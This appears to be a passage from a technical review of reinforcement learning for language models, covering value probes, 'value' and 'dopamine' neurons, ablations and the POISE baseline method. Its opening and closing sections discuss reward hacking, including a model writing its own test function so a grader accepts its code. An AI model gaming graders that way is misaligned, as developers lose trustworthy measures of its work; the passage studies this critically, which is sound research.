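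Relative rewards could also be enough to produce such a model. A policy might sometimes work out how its grader operates and write whatever the grader accepts. If those completions score higher than the others in their groups, training reinforces them. Whether this strengthens a general tendency to look for what graders accept, or only a particular trick, depends on how the model generalises, which cannot be determined from the algebra of the update.

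The exploits in the experiments by Li and colleagues fit either account. A model that writes its own test function may be pursuing the grader's approval, or it may have learned to add a certain block of code to programming answers. Both accounts predict the same behaviour as long as the grader stays the same, but they differ if a new prompt describes a grader that ignores the model's test function. A model with a fixed habit would keep writing the function, while one pursuing the grader's approval would drop it and look for whatever the new grader accepts.

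## Predictions of reward inside models trained without a critic

RLOO and GRPO score each completion against others for the same prompt, and neither requires the policy to predict its own reward. Adding a critic doesn't usually change this, because the critic is normally a separate network and its prediction errors update only its own weights. Those errors would train the policy to predict reward only if the two networks shared layers. Even so, several groups have found that a language model's internal activity can be used to predict whether its answer will be correct.

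Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical reason to look for one. In an idealised setting that also rewards the policy for staying random, the best policy satisfies

$$\log\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)}{\tau},$$

where $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is the next token, $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the values before and after adding that token, and $\tau$ sets the amount of randomness. A good policy might therefore contain information about value. But adding the same constant to every value for a prompt leaves the right-hand side unchanged. Even an ideal policy fixes only how value changes as the completion grows, not the level it starts from, and that level is also what a group baseline removes. Only experiments can show whether a model represents it.

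### Training a value probe

For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of up to several thousand numbers, called the hidden state. A probe is a small separate predictor that takes a hidden state as input, while the language model's weights stay fixed. For their probe, Xu and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units that outputs the expected reward.

They trained it to minimise the temporal-difference error, which is the change in predicted reward from one step to the next or, at the end, the gap between the actual reward and the last prediction:

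$$\delta_t=\gamma V(s_t)-V(s_{t-1}),\qquad \delta_{\text{end}}=R-V(s_T),$$

with $\gamma$ almost equal to 1. If the prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and the answer then proves correct, the errors are 0.5 and 0.2. Training minimises the sum of their squares.

They then took the probe's prediction at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer, and measured how often a problem the model went on to solve got a higher prediction than one it failed (0.5 is chance). To find out how many of the numbers in the hidden state mattered, they removed those with the smallest weights in the probe. The score hardly fell even when only 1 percent remained. They call each number a neuron and the remaining ones value neurons, after brain cells that respond to the value of an option.

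The pattern held in Qwen, Llama and Phi models, and on mathematics, science questions, programming and instruction following. The table compares the scores with those from simply using the length of the question. ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions:

| Model | MATH-500, value neurons | MATH-500, question length | ARC, value neurons | ARC, question length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
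| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The value neurons average 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length, 0.60 for a linear probe on the full hidden state, and 0.52 for the model's stated confidence. The hidden state therefore contains a modest forecast that is mostly missing from what the model states. Xu and colleagues also used the best pruning level for each score, which favors their method. Their listed settings hold out a fifth of each dataset for testing. For MATH-500 that is 100 problems, so each score is uncertain by at least about 0.05.

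### Difficulty or progress

Before the answer begins, a hidden state can reflect only the prompt. The scores in the table therefore measure how well that state predicts which questions are hard for this model. They are not evidence that the model tracks whether its reasoning is going well.

At the last token of a completed answer, the score was mostly above 0.8 on another set of quantitative problems. Differences in difficulty alone can produce a score that high, so it does not show that the probe tracks whether a particular attempt is correct. Suppose a model solves half of the problems 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. A probe that only separates the two kinds of problem would score 0.90, even though it could not distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem. Trained critics had a similar weakness in the tests described near the start, where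 their scores within a problem began near chance.

Xu and colleagues' other probe is more relevant to the question. They split each solution into paragraphs and had the model finish it several times from every break to estimate the success rate at each point. The probe predicted the change in that rate from the paragraph's average hidden state. Again, a small share of the neurons did nearly as well as the full set. They call these dopamine neurons, because dopamine cells in the brain signal the difference between expected and received reward.

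One such neuron, number 1,517 in layer 5, rises in the paper's examples when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes an error. These examples were selected, and the overall relationship is much weaker. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated changes in success rate averaged 0.28 across layers (1 would be perfect), counting only paragraphs that changed the success rate by more than 0.3. With a threshold of 0.1, the correlation was 0.15.

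Selecting large changes also means that a probe could predict their direction from the problem's difficulty alone. On a problem with a success rate of 10 percent, a change larger than 0.3 can only be upward, and on one with a rate of 90 percent it can only be downward. Xu and colleagues partly guard against this by subtracting each neuron's average over the whole response, which removes any constant signal. Their results are still some evidence that the hidden states follow the progress of the reasoning, though only weakly.

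*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found related signals in Llama 3 70B as it learned from examples in its prompt. The text given to the model included the rewards, which is not the case under GRPO.

### Disabling the value neurons

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test for use, Xu and colleagues set the top 1 percent of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time of Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a model trained with verifiable rewards. It normally solves 75.2 percent of MATH-500. For comparison they zeroed the same share of neurons chosen at random, by a probe trained to predict the next token instead of reward, or by Wanda, a method for deciding which parts of a network to prune. These are the accuracies that remained:

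| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token probe | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 73.4 |

Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 also cut accuracy on GSM8K from 93.0 to 52.8 percent and on ARC from 82.2 to 66.2 percent. On two tests of factual recall, accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one and fell by 3.0 points on the other. Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons may be specific to reward and needed for reasoning.

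The damage could have other explanations. A small disturbance is more likely to cause an error somewhere in a long solution than in a short answer. If zeroing the neurons ruined one token in a thousand, it would spoil 63 percent of 1,000-token solutions but only 1 percent of ten-token answers. Accuracy on reasoning problems would then fall sharply while factual recall barely changed, whatever the neurons represent.

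An accuracy of 1.2 percent is also hard to explain as the loss of a reward prediction, since a model without one should still solve easy problems. The result looks more like general damage to the model's ability to write mathematics. The test of factual recall doesn't rule out general damage at layer 5, where the damage was greatest, because it covered only layer 2. Zero may also be an unusual value for some of these neurons, so setting them to zero could disrupt the model as well as remove information.

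Xu and colleagues also caution that the selected neurons may differ between probes trained on different samples, and may overlap with neurons whose activity is very large. Zeroing neurons chosen for very large activity did little harm in layer 2, which is some evidence against overlap as the explanation. Xu and colleagues describe their evidence as causal in the abstract, but more accurately call the results preliminary when discussing the experiments.

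A more informative test would shift the forecast up or down within its normal range and change nothing else. If the model uses the forecast, lowering it might make the model check its work or try another approach, and raising it might make the model stop sooner.

### Using the forecast as a baseline

A training algorithm can use the forecast even if the model does not. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, read the baseline from the policy's hidden states. Their method, POISE, works as follows:

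1. Sample two completions for each prompt and score them.
2. Average the hidden states in one layer over the last few tokens of the prompt, and again over the last few tokens of the reasoning. Add three measures of token entropy.
3. Turn these numbers into a predicted reward with a linear formula.
4. Subtract from each completion's reward the prediction read from the *other* completion.
5. Update the policy with PPO's clipping, then refit the formula on recent data, pairing each completion's numbers with the other completion's reward.

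Suppose the formula gives 0.6 from a correct completion and 0.5 from an incorrect one. Each completion's baseline is the value from the other, so the advantages are $1-0.5=0.5$ for the correct completion and $0-0.6=-0.6$ for the incorrect one. If both were correct, the advantages would be 0.5 and 0.4, so a pair with equal rewards still contributes to the gradient, as it can with SPO's stored success rates.

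Swapping the predictions keeps each baseline independent of the completion it applies to. If the algorithm instead used $b(y)$, the prediction read from the same completion $y$, the average update would become

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b(y))\,s\big]=\nabla_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[R]-\mathbb{E}[b(y)]\big),$$

with the function $b$ held fixed. Training would then raise the success rate and at the same time lower the forecast, favouring completions whose hidden states look like those of failures. When Choi and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on seven mathematics competitions was 40.7 percent, compared with 50.1 for the full method.

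POISE has a steadier baseline than RLOO with two completions. On a prompt with a success rate of 50 percent, using the other completion's reward as the baseline adds 0.25 to the variance of the advantage, while a forecast with a typical error of 0.2 adds only 0.04. On a prompt with a success rate of 95 percent, the two baselines are about equally noisy. POISE can also use four times as many prompts as a method with groups of eight, for the same number of completions. Choi and colleagues measured the effect of using more prompts with fewer completions each, separately from the choice of baseline, by using known pass rates as baselines. They found noisier gradients with eight completions per prompt than with one, most clearly when the prompts covered several subjects.

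They trained two models on six kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and logic, and averaged accuracy over 17 benchmarks. They did not run plain GRPO, so DAPO is the nearest comparison:

| Method | Completions per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 50.2 | 34.8 |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| PPO with a critic | 1 | 57.2 | 49.3 |
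| POISE | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

POISE, RLOO and DAPO were given the same computing time, two days on four GPUs for the Qwen model and six days for OLMo. POISE adds little computation to each update, since the trainer has to run the policy over the completions anyway and fitting a linear formula takes little computation compared with training PPO's critic. Its lead over PPO of 0.6 to 0.9 points may be noise, because there is only one score per setting. The result still shows that a reading of the policy that takes little computation can replace a critic without clearly lowering scores, at least when the critic serves only as a baseline.

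POISE's forecasts were fairly accurate. On one set of mathematics problems, their correlation with the average reward over eight completions was 0.87 for Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.68 for a separately trained critic. POISE's formula had the higher correlation in 18 of 20 pairings of models and datasets. Much of this lead seems to come from using a finished completion, since the critic was given only the prompt. In a similar test that used one input at a time, the correlation was 0.57 for the prompt's hidden states, 0.78 for token entropy and 0.82 for the hidden states at the end of the reasoning.

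The formula learns to predict the reward of a different completion, so it learns about the prompt, and those figures don't show that the hidden states track the reasoning. An attempt improves the prediction because it indicates how hard the problem was for the model. Entropy is also an ordinary output of the policy, so it doesn't require a hidden forecast.

Choi and colleagues survey earlier studies on both sides of this distinction. Cencerrado and colleagues' *No Answer Needed* predicts accuracy from the question alone, and Zhu and colleagues' *The LLM Already Knows* estimates how difficult a question is for a model. Zhang and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* instead reads hidden states so that a model can verify its own answers.

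### Before and after reinforcement learning

Xu and colleagues also looked for value neurons in Qwen-2.5-7B, a base model, and in SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero, two models that other developers had trained from it with verifiable rewards. They selected the top 1 percent of neurons in each model, so random selections would overlap by 1 percent. The base model's selection overlapped with SimpleRL-Zoo's by about 44 percent and with PPO-Zero's by 45 percent, and the two trained models' selections overlapped by 38 percent.

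The forecast therefore seems to exist before reinforcement learning. This comparison covers only the positions of the neurons, not the accuracy of the probes, so it doesn't show whether training strengthens the signal. Some of the overlap could also come from the method itself if it tends to select neurons with large activity, which would probably keep their positions through fine-tuning.

Choi and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their formula reached correlations of 0.56 to 0.84 on two distilled DeepSeek models, which were trained to imitate a larger model's solutions, without reinforcement learning. The larger model was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so the distilled models were still indirectly influenced by it.

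POISE also gives the most direct evidence about training without a critic. The formula's errors never adjust the policy's weights, so the loss doesn't train the policy to make its success easy to predict. Yet the forecasts stayed about equally accurate throughout training, while the Qwen model's average reward rose from about 0.45 to 0.65. Reinforcement learning didn't erase the signal or visibly strengthen it, though the signal may have moved or changed form, since the algorithm kept refitting the formula.

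Neither paper isolates the effect of a critic. Xu and colleagues do not say which of their two trained models used one, and the models also come from different training pipelines. A clean comparison would start several copies of one base model on the same prompts and train them in four ways:

- with RLOO
- with PPO and a separate critic
- with PPO and a critic that shares the policy's layers
- with RLOO and random rewards

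Each method would need several runs. The researchers would then train identical probes on the base model and every trained copy, using the same stored completions, and score how well each probe separates correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem. If the prediction task matters, only probes on the copy with shared layers should score higher than the rest. If learning from reward strengthens the forecast, probes on all three copies trained with real rewards should score higher than those on the base model and the copy trained with random rewards.

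### A forecast is not a goal

Even if a future probe predicted reward perfectly from a model's hidden states, that would not show that the model tries to obtain reward. A doctor can predict from a patient's symptoms how long an illness will last without wanting it to last that long. A forecast becomes part of a goal when a system compares its possible actions and chooses the one with the highest predicted reward.

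The two papers use the forecast in different ways. Xu and colleagues built a search program that has a model write four candidates for the next paragraph and keeps the one with the highest score from the dopamine probe. Accuracy on MATH-500 averaged 72.3 percent over three models, compared with 66.1 percent when the program chose at random. The model's weights are the same in both cases. The program selects the paragraphs, and nothing in the experiment shows the model making that choice itself. In POISE, the training algorithm subtracts the forecast from the reward, so a higher forecast for a prompt means less credit for a correct answer.

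The experiments also don't distinguish a forecast of reward from a forecast of correctness, because the checker's verdict was the label for both. The two forecasts should differ when a checker has a loophole, as with the LeetCode grader that runs the model's own test function. If a completion passes only by exploiting that loophole, a forecast of reward should be high even though a forecast of correctness should be low.

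A signal that passed this test would show only that the model represents what the grader will accept. To show that the model pursues it, researchers would have to change the reward forecast for one option without changing the option itself, and find that the model switches to whichever option then has the higher forecast, even when that option is a worse answer. Xu and colleagues mention reward-seeking as a possible application of their probes and describe the connection as a hypothesis that still needs direct tests.
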